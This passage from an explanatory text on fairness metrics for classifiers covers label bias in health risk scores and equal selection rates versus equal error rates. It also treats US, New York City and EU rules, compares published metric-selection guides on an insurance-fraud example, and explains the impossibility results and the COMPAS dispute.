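A label can also be objective and complete but measure the wrong thing. US health systems use risk scores to allocate limited places in programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that the algorithms behind these scores often predict future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. But spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so their care costs more.

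In a 2019 study of one commercial algorithm of this kind, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. According to figures that Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) take from the study in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. (In *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* the same figures read like the share of Black patients who get help, which would be a selection rate.) Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that the algorithm was competent at predicting the wrong thing. An auditor who used spending as the label could easily have approved it.

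The numbers come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues warned against applying them elsewhere. But any organisation that predicts a recorded quantity because it is easy to obtain runs the same risk.

Independence would have been a poor remedy here. About 13 percent of people in the United States are Black, so if the patients had matched the population, equal selection rates would have given Black patients about 13 percent of the places, less than the 17.7 percent they got from the biased algorithm. Neither worldview fits the case, because the records were misleading and the groups were even less equal than the records suggested. Obermeyer and colleagues made the selection more accurate and more equitable by predicting a more direct measure of medical need. An organisation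 that distrusts its label should look for a better one before it gives up on error rates. Ragnedda and Ruiu also recommend that auditors record who chose the target, which stand-ins the developers used and why those represent the real goal.

### Objections to equal selection rates

The main objection to independence is that an organisation can satisfy it by selecting carelessly, as the insurer could by flagging three more honest men. In the example with the biased reviewers, the employer can raise group B's selection rate to 50 percent, equal to group A's, by choosing 12 more people. If it draws them at random from the 62 it passed over, only about four will be qualified, and the group's true FNR will fall from 44 to roughly 35 percent. If it rereads the applications and finds 12 qualified people, the FNR will fall to 20 percent, the same as in group A.

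Fairlearn's guide recommends some caution about building demographic parity into a model's training, since the constraint leaves open which members of a group the model selects. Demographic parity is more useful as a warning. When selection rates differ, the organisation should find out why and improve how it judges the disadvantaged group, rather than simply selecting more of its members.

Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two effects cancel out in the group's overall rates. Individuals in the group still face different rules from everyone else. To detect this, Ferrara and co-authors estimate how much each feature contributed to each decision, then train a second classifier to guess a person's group from those contributions. If it guesses better than chance, they conclude that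 the model treats the groups differently. This test is demanding, because a model can fail it by using a legitimate feature that is more common in one group.

Another objection is that independence ignores real differences. Its defenders can answer with conditional statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect *D*:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*, *D* = *d*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *D* = *d*), for every group *a* and every value *d*.

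Ruf and Detyniecki suggest previous convictions for fraud as a possible *D* for the insurer, and working hours for a model that estimates salaries. Conditioning on *D* can change whether decisions look fair, as university admissions show. Suppose one department admits 60 percent of its applicants and another admits 20 percent, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department and 80 of 100 women apply to the second, with the rest applying to the other, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. Similarly, men were more likely to get into graduate programs at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, but according to Fairlearn's guide, only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed a bias against men.

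It is hard to decide which factors are legitimate. If insurers have investigated one group more often, its members will have more convictions for the same conduct, and conditioning on convictions will make the disparity look justified. Shorter working hours may reflect a free choice or a lack of childcare. If *D* is the true label, conditional parity is the same as equalised odds. Anyone who conditions on *D* but refuses to condition on the label is therefore claiming that *D* is more trustworthy, and should be able to explain why. Splitting the data also creates smaller groups and more comparisons, so some gaps will appear by chance.

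### Legal rules on selection rates

Some laws focus on selection rates regardless of what errors cost. In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) states that the agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) keeps the same threshold. The employer with the biased reviewers would fail this test even though its measured error rates are equal, because 38 percent is 0.76 of 50 percent. The employer who interviewed two women out of ten and both men would also fail.

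A disparity in selection rates does not by itself prove discrimination. Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a plaintiff has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, so evidence about the work itself can decide the case. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

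Fairlearn's guide rejects using the four-fifths rule as a general test of fairness, as developers often do, because the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law and passing it does not make a model fair or even lawful. Like any fixed threshold, the rule also raises false alarms when the groups are small.

#### The US guidelines in late 2026

The federal government is withdrawing the guidelines. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a 9 June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that they are unconstitutional. It argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who is liable for effects alone will be tempted to make decisions by race to avoid a lawsuit. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion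 exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The opinion would still allow statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

Their reasoning also puts policies of equal representation at legal risk, because they regard even a race-neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. A US employer who adopts independence as a policy therefore needs legal advice before adjusting anyone's score or threshold.

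The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has already stopped investigations based on disparate impact. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the proposal to the White House for review. The federal personnel office acted sooner, removing references to the guidelines from its own regulations effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

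Title VII remains in force. According to the National Law Review, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and employers can answer them with evidence of business necessity. But employers lose the official method for producing that evidence. Courts may continue to use the old principles without the guidelines, so an employer who stops comparing selection rates takes a risk.

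#### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in December 2021, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers who use them must obtain a bias audit and publish the results. For a tool that selects candidates, auditors must divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. They do this separately for sex and for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but the city sets no minimum. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that employers do not have to act on the result. The law therefore lets them keep a tool with a large gap, although publishing the gap may help someone who sues under another law.

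The law was still in effect in August 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), but the city had enforced it weakly. The New York State Comptroller audited the enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The auditors criticised how the city handled complaints and found inaccuracies in its compliance reviews. The responsible city department has promised to adopt most of their recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

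The European Union's AI Act regulates procedures for high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and for deciding on public benefits. It prescribes neither a fairness metric nor a maximum gap between groups. Developers must examine their data for possible bias and put the system through a conformity assessment. Some organisations that use such systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe this assessment as covering the context of use, the groups affected, the risks to them and the arrangements for redress. The Act encourages organisations to involve those groups "where appropriate" but does not require it in every case.

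Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even once they apply, a developer in the European Union could comply with the Act and still have to choose between equal selection rates and equal error rates, subject to separate laws against discrimination.

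## What the published selection guides recommend

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation leaves the choice of fairness criterion as open as the AI Act does. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that the decision falls to the companies that provide the systems, to standards bodies and eventually to courts that interpret discrimination law. Several published guides use a series of questions about the application to help the user arrive at a criterion.

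For insurance fraud, the guides all focus on the same error, investigating an honest claimant, but they use different denominators to calculate its rate. The Fairness Compass does not direct a user who is worried about false accusations to the false positive rate (FPR), which divides the number of these errors by the number of honest claimants.

### The nine questions of the Fairness Compass

Ruf and Detyniecki, who work for the insurance group AXA, published the Fairness Compass in 2021 as a diagram and an interactive web page. The table lists the Compass's questions in the order Ruf and Detyniecki explain them.

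| Question | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1. Does a policy require equal representation? | Yes: only independence |
| 2. If so, in equal numbers or equal proportions? | Numbers: equal selection parity. Proportions: demographic parity |
| 3. Are base rates equal, or should the criterion treat them as equal? | Yes: only independence. No: separation or sufficiency |
| 4. Is a reliable ground truth available? | No, and nobody can produce one: independence |
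| 5. Does a legitimate variable explain the difference between groups? | Yes: conditional statistical parity |
| 6. Do the labels contain human bias? | Yes, and correction fails: independence |
| 7. Does fairness depend more on precision or on recall? | Precision: sufficiency. Recall: separation |
| 8. Is the output a score or a label? | Score: calibration or balance. Label: the criteria in the next row |
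| 9. Which errors matter most? | One kind: predictive parity, equal opportunity or predictive equality. Both kinds: conditional use accuracy equality or equalised odds |

Balance, in the eighth row, is a version of equal error rates for scores. It compares the average scores of people with the same true label, so honest women should not get higher fraud scores on average than honest men. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest using a score when a person makes the final decision and wants room for interpretation, as in lending, and a predicted label when processing is automatic, as in online marketing.

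The seventh question is for choosing between the two families that use the label. Ruf and Detyniecki's general rule is that fairness often depends on precision when a positive prediction has a punitive effect on the person, and often on recall when it brings help that the person would otherwise go without. Equal precision leads to sufficiency, and equal recall leads to separation. They do not describe the exceptions to this rule.

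In their example of a punitive outcome, an insurer suspects some claimants, and it could be fair to limit how many are wrongly suspected. This requires precision that is both high and equal across groups. In their example of a helpful outcome, a lender grants loans, and fairness could mean approving an equally high share of the creditworthy applicants in each group, which is equal recall.

At the ninth question they suggest adding the expected benefits and harms to the confusion matrix, which amounts to drawing up a harm table. By then the user has chosen a family of criteria and can use the harms only to choose within it. They would generally equalise both error rates for high-risk applications such as face recognition, which should work equally well for all skin types. For low-risk applications they would accept a gap in one rate. For example, they would let a job advertisement reach unsuitable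 men more often than unsuitable women, as long as suitable men and women are equally likely to see it.

Users of the web page can highlight their path through the diagram and attach a reason to each answer. Ruf and Detyniecki argue that sharing this record explains and justifies the choice to the people affected, and so builds trust. They don't test this claim, and they describe their application to insurance fraud as a thought experiment. The record does help a claimant who disagrees with the choice see which answer to dispute. But it can justify the result only if the right alternatives were included in the questions.

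### Why concern about false accusations does not lead to equal FPR

Ruf and Detyniecki illustrate the seventh question, which is about precision, with fictional data on insurance fraud. Men and women have equal base rates in that data, so an insurer answering the questions in order would stop at the third, where independence is the only criterion left, and would not reach the seventh.

Suppose instead that the base rates differ, as they usually do in real data, and that the insurer trusts its labels. Investigations burden the people selected, so the insurer chooses precision. It wants a label rather than a score, and it worries about false positives. These choices lead to predictive parity, which means equal false discovery rates across groups.

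The insurer cannot reach equal FPR (predictive equality) by this route. Predictive equality belongs to separation, and Ruf and Detyniecki state that the choice between precision and recall determines the family. The diagram is consistent with this, since the questions about output and error types appear once on each branch. The precision branch can end in calibration, predictive parity or conditional use accuracy equality. The recall branch can end in predictive equality, equal opportunity, equalised odds or balance. To reach predictive equality, the insurer would first have to answer that fairness depends more on recall, which here is the share of fraudulent claims that it catches, and then choose false positives as the error that matters. Someone worried about honest claimants has no reason to choose recall in the first step.

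This happens because the seventh question uses precision and recall, and neither counts the true negatives, the honest claimants the classifier does not flag. The FPR's denominator includes them. In a foreword to Ruf and Detyniecki's booklet edition, the computer scientist Toon Calders describes the choice as one between specificity and sensitivity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, but specificity is one minus the FPR. If the diagram had offered the choice between specificity and sensitivity, the worried insurer would have reached equal FPR.

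The insurer's classifier flags 13 men, 7 of them correctly, and 8 women, 2 of them correctly. Suppose it is improved so that it also catches the five fraudulent claims by women that it now misses, and nothing else changes. It then flags 13 women, 7 of them correctly, so precision is the same for both genders and the insurer satisfies the criterion that the Compass recommends. But the same six honest women and six honest men still face an investigation, and the FPR is still 43 percent for women and 21 percent for men.

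The rule's recommendation also depends on which outcome the developer calls positive. In the earlier lending example, a bank refuses 10 of 80 good borrowers and 15 of 20 bad ones. If its model predicts repayment, a positive prediction brings a loan. The Compass then leads to recall, and the bank checks whether it refuses the same share of good borrowers in each group (10/80 overall). If the model predicts default, a positive prediction brings a refusal, which is punitive. The Compass then leads to precision, and the bank checks whether the same share of refused applicants in each group were good borrowers (10/25 overall). The bank makes the same decisions in both cases, but the recommended family changes from separation to sufficiency.

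### Aequitas and the Fairness Tree

The audit toolkit Aequitas, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2018, also distinguishes punitive from assistive actions, but it does not tie either kind to one family. It lets users compare false positives by the FDR, the FPR or both for punitive or very expensive interventions, and false negatives by the FOR, the FNR or both for assistive ones.

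This rule gives the bank the same options whichever outcome it calls positive, because switching the positive class only swaps the names of the rates. The reference to expense is less helpful, because it mixes the organisation's losses with harm to the people selected, which a harm table lists in separate columns.

Before the release, the developers asked data scientists and policymakers to try the toolkit on real projects. Both groups complained that it had too many metrics and no guidance on connecting them to the problem at hand. In response, the developers designed the Fairness Tree with policymakers. Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?* presents a pilot version from Carnegie Mellon University, also meant to match a criterion to the goals of a particular policy.

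The handbook from the City of Amsterdam reprints the Aequitas tree. Its first question is whether fairness concerns representation or errors. Users who choose representation then choose between equal numbers and equal proportions. Users who choose errors have to decide whether they trust the labels. If they do, they classify the intervention as punitive or assistive and choose the people among whom errors should be equally common. That last choice is a choice of denominator in plain words:

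| Whose chances should be equal? | Punitive intervention | Assistive intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | false positive share | false negatives as a share of the group |
| People with the same decision | FDR, among those selected | FOR, among those passed over |
| People with the same true need or guilt | FPR, among those who should not be selected | FNR, among those with need |

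One of the three punitive options is an honest person's chance of a false accusation, and the user can find it without specifying anything about recall. The handbook explains all three with a fraud model, so the insurer can follow them directly.

The tree has a separate branch, leading to equal recall, for assistive programmes that can reach only a small fraction of the people in need. Equal recall means equal FNR, but the choice of metric affects the measured disparity because Aequitas divides one group's rate by that of a reference group. Suppose a programme reaches 2 percent of the people in need in one group and 1 percent in another. The ratio of the recalls is 2, a large disparity. The FNRs are 98 and 99 percent, so their ratio is almost 1.

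#### An audit that measured the base rate

In one of the toolkit's test cases, a US city planned to offer tailored support to the 150 people most likely to reoffend within six months, out of about 400,000. The developers classified the support as assistive but decided that the FNR was unsuitable with so few places, so they used the FOR. The tree that Amsterdam reprints would have led them to use recall instead. The FOR was 5.6 percent for African Americans and 3.5 percent for white people, and the developers treated the ratio of 1.6 as a sign of bias.

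That gap shows almost nothing about the model. The model selected only 0.055 percent of African Americans and 0.028 percent of white people. The FOR covers everyone it didn't select, so in each group it is practically the same as the base rate. Even if every selected African American would have reoffended, selecting them lowered the group's FOR by less than 0.06 percentage points, so no choice of 150 people could have closed the gap of 2.1 points.

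The model's overall precision was 73 percent. If that held in both groups, its recall would have been about 0.7 percent for African Americans and 0.6 percent for white people. Among people who would reoffend, African Americans would therefore have been slightly more likely to get the support they needed. The developers chose the right error by their own rule, but the denominator they used made this small advantage look like a disadvantage.

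### The adaptations in Amsterdam and Singapore

Amsterdam's handbook adds equalised odds to the tree as a criterion for both punitive and assistive interventions. It also lets a team use different definitions of fairness for different purposes, provided it states each purpose and keeps the results separate. To help people choose, the handbook recommends simulating different confusion matrices to show stakeholders what a disparity would look like. This is good advice because stakeholders who see equal precision alongside unequal FPRs can decide whether they would accept that result before anyone commits to a metric.

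The handbook is less careful about labels, stating that people can generally trust them in most datasets. As the previous section showed, however, records of fraud, medical need and job performance can all be misleading. For users who do not trust the labels, the handbook recommends counterfactual fairness, under which changing a person's group would leave the decision unchanged. The Compass recommends independence, which requires equal selection rates across groups, for the same users. Counterfactual fairness requires a model of how group membership affects every other feature, and the handbook notes that people rarely agree on one. An organisation with bad labels may find independence easier to check.

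AI Verify is a testing toolkit from Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation adapted the Aequitas tree for beginners and reduced it to three questions:

- Does fairness in this case mean equal representation, few wrong predictions or many correct ones?
- Is the main concern that qualified people receive an opportunity or go without it, or that unqualified people do?
- Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

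None of them concerns the quality of the labels. In the foundation's worked example, a model predicts who will get a job. The user answers that they want correct predictions, that they care about qualified candidates who receive an offer, and that people take part in the decision. These answers lead to an equal true positive rate (equal recall).

The AI Verify Foundation's *Select fairness metrics using fairness tree* requires the user to name a favourable resource, the group that should receive it and the group that should not, rather than relying on the words "punitive" and "assistive". It gives bail as a possible resource, with people who will not reoffend as the qualified group. The insurer could enter prompt payment as the resource and honest claimants as the qualified group. Having to state in ordinary words who deserves what protects the user against the naming trap.

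The third question determines the metric's denominator. If the decision depends heavily on the model, the metric divides by the number of predictions of one kind; otherwise, it divides by the number of people with the same true label. The answer is unclear for the insurer, because the classifier alone decides whether to delay a payment, but an investigator decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The insurer would measure the share of investigated claimants who are honest if the "final decision" is the delay, or the share of honest claimants who are investigated if it is the finding of fraud. Human involvement affects how much harm a flag does, as the harm table showed, but it is no reason to change whose risk the insurer measures. The question in the Aequitas tree, about whose chances should be equal, is better because it addresses the denominator directly.

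#### Diagrams that rule criteria out

Each path through these trees ends in one recommendation. By contrast, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a review by Makhlouf and co-authors, contains a diagram in which some nodes recommend a criterion, others warn that one is unsuitable and others forbid one. Users may adopt any criterion that has no warning or prohibition along their path, even if the diagram does not recommend it. The review justifies this caution on the grounds that a badly chosen criterion can do damage in either direction. It can show unfairness where there is none, as the city's audit did, or hide unfairness that exists.

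This design suits the insurer better than the Compass does. A diagram of this kind could include a warning against demographic parity and leave both equal FDR and equal FPR as options, so the insurer would know it still had to choose between them.

#### Decisions with more than two outcomes

The trees are written for systems that sort people into two classes. Many decisions have more than two outcomes, such as hospital urgency levels or credit tiers. AI Verify handles these by treating each class in turn as positive and all the others together as negative. Grazioso and colleagues warn that merging classes this way can hide differences between them.

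Suppose the insurer can pay a claim, ask for documents or open a full investigation. If it groups the last two outcomes into one class, it might find that honest men and women are equally likely to have their payment delayed. It would not notice if honest men were usually asked for a receipt while honest women were usually investigated. Grazioso and colleagues also say that equal opportunity and predictive equality do not generalise to several classes, because both depend on a single positive class. A user with three outcomes therefore cannot simply adopt the result of a two-class tree.

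### The same insurance claims in each guide

For the original 63 claims, the guides lead to the following comparisons. The last column divides the women's rate by the men's, as Aequitas does.

| Guide and answers | Rate to equalise | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, base rates equal | selection rate | 0.31 | 0.38 | 1.23 |
| Compass, base rates assumed to differ, precision | FDR | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.63 |
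| Aequitas and Amsterdam, everyone in the group | false positive share | 0.14 | 0.29 | 2.00 |
| Aequitas and Amsterdam, people investigated | FDR | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| Aequitas and Amsterdam, honest claimants | FPR | 0.21 | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| AI Verify, model decides | FDR | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| AI Verify, staff decide | FPR | 0.21 | 0.43 | 2.00 |

Every row except the first counts the same 12 honest people whom the classifier wrongly flagged. The denominator changes the size of the gap, but women are worse off in every row.

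Aequitas lets users set how large a disparity they will tolerate. Its example is the 80 percent rule, which accepts any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The selection rates in the first row pass, with a ratio of 1.23, but all the error rates fail by a wide margin. An insurer that followed the Compass literally and applied this tolerance would find no problem with a classifier that investigates honest women twice as often as honest men.

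The guides agree more closely on the scarce subsidy. The Compass and the Aequitas tree both lead to recall, the Compass because a subsidy helps the person selected and the tree because the city can reach only a small fraction of the people in need. AI Verify would also lead to recall if the city cared about qualified applicants who receive the subsidy and let staff make the final decision.

### Mistakes in the guides that users could copy

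A user who arrives at the right criterion can still calculate the wrong figure, because several guides contain errors in their definitions.

Amsterdam's handbook correctly explains equalised odds as equal FPR and equal true positive rates, but prints the formula for precision. The mistake could hide a serious disparity. In the example where the improved classifier catches all fraud by women, precision is 7/13 for both genders, so anyone using the printed formula would conclude that equalised odds holds. But the classifier misses half of the fraud by men, and its FPR is 43 percent for women and 21 percent for men.

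The handbook also gives the correct formula for the selection rate under demographic parity, but calls it the "Positive Predictive Value", another name for precision. Someone who looked up that name in a software library would compare precisions of 54 and 25 percent instead of selection rates of 31 and 38 percent. In the handbook's diagram of the confusion matrix, the FDR has the same formula as the negative predictive value, the share of unselected people who were rightly passed over.

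AI Verify's guide swaps the definitions of equal FNR and equal FPR. It defines equal FNR as comparing errors among people whose actual value is negative, and equal FPR as comparing errors among people whose actual value is positive. If the insurer treats prompt payment as the positive outcome, it needs the FNR to measure the share of honest claimants who are not paid promptly. If it followed the printed definition, it would instead measure the share of fraudulent claimants who are paid promptly.

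The same guide defines disparate impact as a ratio of the numbers of positive predictions, although the usual measure is a ratio of rates. The insurer flagged 8 women and 13 men, a ratio of 0.62, which suggests that men are worse off. But women were flagged at 1.23 times the rate of men, so women are worse off.

The Aequitas paper defines statistical parity as each group making up an equal share of the people selected. Most of the literature uses that term for equal selection rates, which the paper calls parity of impact. The paper also describes calibration as similar to equalised odds, although the two generally conflict when base rates differ.

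These mistakes in the documentation do not show that the accompanying software calculates anything incorrectly. Users can guard against them by writing out the numerator and denominator in words and checking the result by hand on a small table like the insurer's. It is better to do this before looking at the real disparities, because a wrong formula is harder to notice when users like its result.

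### Evidence that people use the guides

The Aequitas tree has the clearest record of adoption, because Amsterdam included it in its handbook and AI Verify built an adapted version into its software. AI Verify's users must select metrics through the tree to prepare a summary report, and the software prompts them to document their reasons. The 2018 Aequitas paper reports more than 2,400 sessions by 1,300 users of the web application. Those figures show interest in the toolkit, but a visitor can run an audit without following the tree or acting on its result.

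The developers also describe three audits with public agencies, two of which do not follow the tree as Amsterdam prints it. In the audit of the city's support programme, they used the FOR instead of recall. The other audit was for a police department that wanted to identify officers at risk of a harmful encounter with the public. The department could respond with training or counselling, and it began using the system in November 2017. The developers did not classify this case as either punitive or assistive, and they compared both the FDR and the FOR. This makes sense because an officer may resent being singled out, and the public suffers if the department misses someone dangerous.

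The remaining audit concerned a clinic that wanted to keep HIV patients in treatment and could offer extra help to about 10 percent of them. The developers treated the help as assistive and examined the FOR and the FNR. Among patients whom the model did not select, 8.9 percent of men and 5.7 percent of women dropped out, compared with 10 and 6.4 percent under rules written by clinicians. The model missed fewer people, but the ratio of the men's rate to the women's was 1.56 under both methods. The paper calls the model less biased for both sexes, although the disparity between them had not changed by the toolkit's measure. The ratio between white and African American patients improved from 1.39 under the clinicians' rules to 1.19 under the model.

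The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI includes the Compass. The OECD's *Human resource management* (2023) applies it to decisions about promoting men and women, but describes the case as a fictional thought experiment. Like the insurance example, the case shows how to use the diagram, but not whether it helped anyone make a better decision. Amsterdam, by contrast, applied its approach to its own welfare fraud model.

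## Separation or sufficiency

An insurer that considers needless investigations more harmful than missed fraud still has to choose between separation and sufficiency, because both families cover both errors. Needless investigations enter the FPR under separation and the FDR under sufficiency, while missed fraud enters the FNR and the FOR. The insurer therefore has to decide whether to measure needless investigations as a share of all honest claimants (FPR) or of all claimants investigated (FDR).

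### Two errors and three denominators

| Errors divided by | False positives | False negatives | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same label | FPR, among those who should not be selected | FNR, among those who should be selected | separation |
| People with the same decision | FDR, among those selected | FOR, among those passed over | sufficiency |
| Everyone in the group | false positive share | false negative share | neither |

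*Parity Measures*, an online chapter on evaluating classifiers, sorts the usual metrics by the same three denominators. Each denominator suits a different person's complaint.

The FPR matters to an honest woman who has not yet filed her claim. She can object that honest women are investigated more often than honest men, although neither group has done anything to deserve it. A woman whom the classifier has already flagged can object to the FDR instead. If flags on women's claims are wrong more often than flags on men's claims, an investigator who is equally suspicious of every flagged claimant is too suspicious of women.

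The same distinction applies to false negatives. People who need a place in a care programme can complain about the FNR if the programme misses a larger share of the sick people in their group than in others. Someone the programme has passed over wants to know how far to trust that decision, which depends on the FOR.

A community organisation that speaks for a whole group may care most about the total burden on its members, which is the false positive share. This share equals both (1 − base rate) × FPR and selection rate × FDR, so equalising FPR or FDR leaves the burden unequal whenever the other factor differs between the groups.

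The insurer also has a reason to track the FDR, because every false flag wastes an investigator's time. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profits, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. This concern reasonably applies to precision, which a company would measure even if it didn't care about fairness. But flagged claimants also have an interest in high precision.

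### What unequal base rates rule out

The three denominators would matter less if one classifier could equalise all the rates. An identity that Chouldechova uses shows why it usually cannot. Let *p* be a group's base rate. The classifier correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For each person it flags correctly, it flags FDR/(1 − FDR) people wrongly, so the wrongly flagged make up *p*(1 − FNR) × FDR/(1 − FDR) of the group. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of the group that should not be flagged, gives

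FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same FDR and the same FNR but different base rates, the first factor differs and so must the FPR.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 400 people in A and 200 in B should be selected. One classifier has a precision of 75 percent and a recall of 60 percent in both groups. Another has a false positive rate of 10 percent and a recall of 60 percent in both.

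| | A, equal precision | B, equal precision | A, equal FPR | B, equal FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 240 | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Missed | 160 | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| Rightly passed over | 520 | 760 | 540 | 720 |
| FPR | 13.3% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| FDR | 25% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| FNR | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| FOR | 23.5% | 9.5% | 22.9% | 10% |
| False positive share | 8% | 4% | 6% | 8% |

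An organisation that cares only about false positives has to decide which group will have grounds to complain. If it equalises precision, an innocent member of group A is 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. If it equalises the false positive rate instead, a flagged member of group B is twice as likely to be innocent as a flagged member of group A.

The classifier with equal precision does not fully satisfy sufficiency, because its FOR is far higher in group A. The classifier with equal FPR also has equal FNR, so it satisfies separation in full.

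A more accurate classifier would reduce the gap in FPR but not the ratio. If precision and recall both rose to 90 percent in both groups, the FPR would fall to 6.7 percent in group A and 2.5 percent in group B. The gap would shrink from 8.3 points to 4.2, but innocent members of group A would still be 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as those of group B. This ratio equals the ratio of *p*/(1 − *p*) in the two groups, here 0.67 to 0.25. An auditor who compares groups by ratios, as Aequitas does, would see no improvement.

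#### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between groups, a classifier with equal precision cannot also have both equal FPR and equal FNR. A classifier that never flags anyone wrongly is an exception, because its FDR and FPR are zero in both groups and it can miss the same share of positives in each.

Under this result, an organisation can equalise any two of precision, FPR and FNR across groups, but not all three. It can therefore equalise both measures of false positives, FDR and FPR, if it accepts more missed cases. In the example, both groups can have an FDR of 25 percent and an FPR of 5 percent, but only if recall in group A falls from 60 to 22.5 percent. The classifier would then miss 310 of the 400 people in group A whom it should select. Chouldechova points out that sacrificing one error rate to equalise the other may just move the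 harm from one set of people to another, and thinks that unequal precision may be preferable in some cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues' result for scores uses balance instead of equal error rates. A score can satisfy calibration within groups, balance among people with a positive label and balance among people with a negative label only if base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect.

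The reason is a matter of counting. If scores are calibrated within a group, they add up to the number of people with a positive label, so the average score equals the base rate *p*. Let *u* be the average score of people with a positive label and *v* the average score of the rest. Then *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v* = *p*, which rearranges to

*v* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *u*).

Suppose scores are calibrated in both groups, and the share of people who should be selected, *p*, is 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B. If the people who should be selected have an average score *u* of 0.6 in both groups, the average score *v* of everyone else is 0.27 in group A and 0.10 in group B. When *p* differs, *u* and *v* can both be equal across the groups only if *u* is 1 and *v* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

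This theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, so replacing the algorithm with a panel of experts would not avoid it. It also holds approximately, in that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

Requiring only nearly equal precision across groups can leave a useful choice of error rates. Chouldechova calculated which error rates a recidivism tool could have if its precision differed slightly between Black and white defendants, and found that even small differences allow a wide range. The theorems rule out exact equality on every measure, but they do not show that every compromise is bad or which measure deserves priority.

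### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a tool sold by the company Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the newsroom ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called the tool biased against Black people. They described Brisha Borden, a Black eighteen-year-old who got a score of 8 after trying to ride off on a child's bicycle. Two years later she had no new charges. Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery, got a 3 after shoplifting and later broke into a warehouse.

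Two cases are too few to evaluate a tool, so the investigators also collected scores and court records for thousands of defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts below. It treats scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and uses a new arrest within two years as the label.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
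| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FDR | 37% | 41% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% |
| False positive share | 22% | 14% |

ProPublica based its case on the false positive rate. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45 percent of Black people had a higher-risk score, compared with 23 percent of white people. Northpointe replied that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates, and that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, a similar share of each group was not rearrested (37 percent of Black people and 41 percent of white people).

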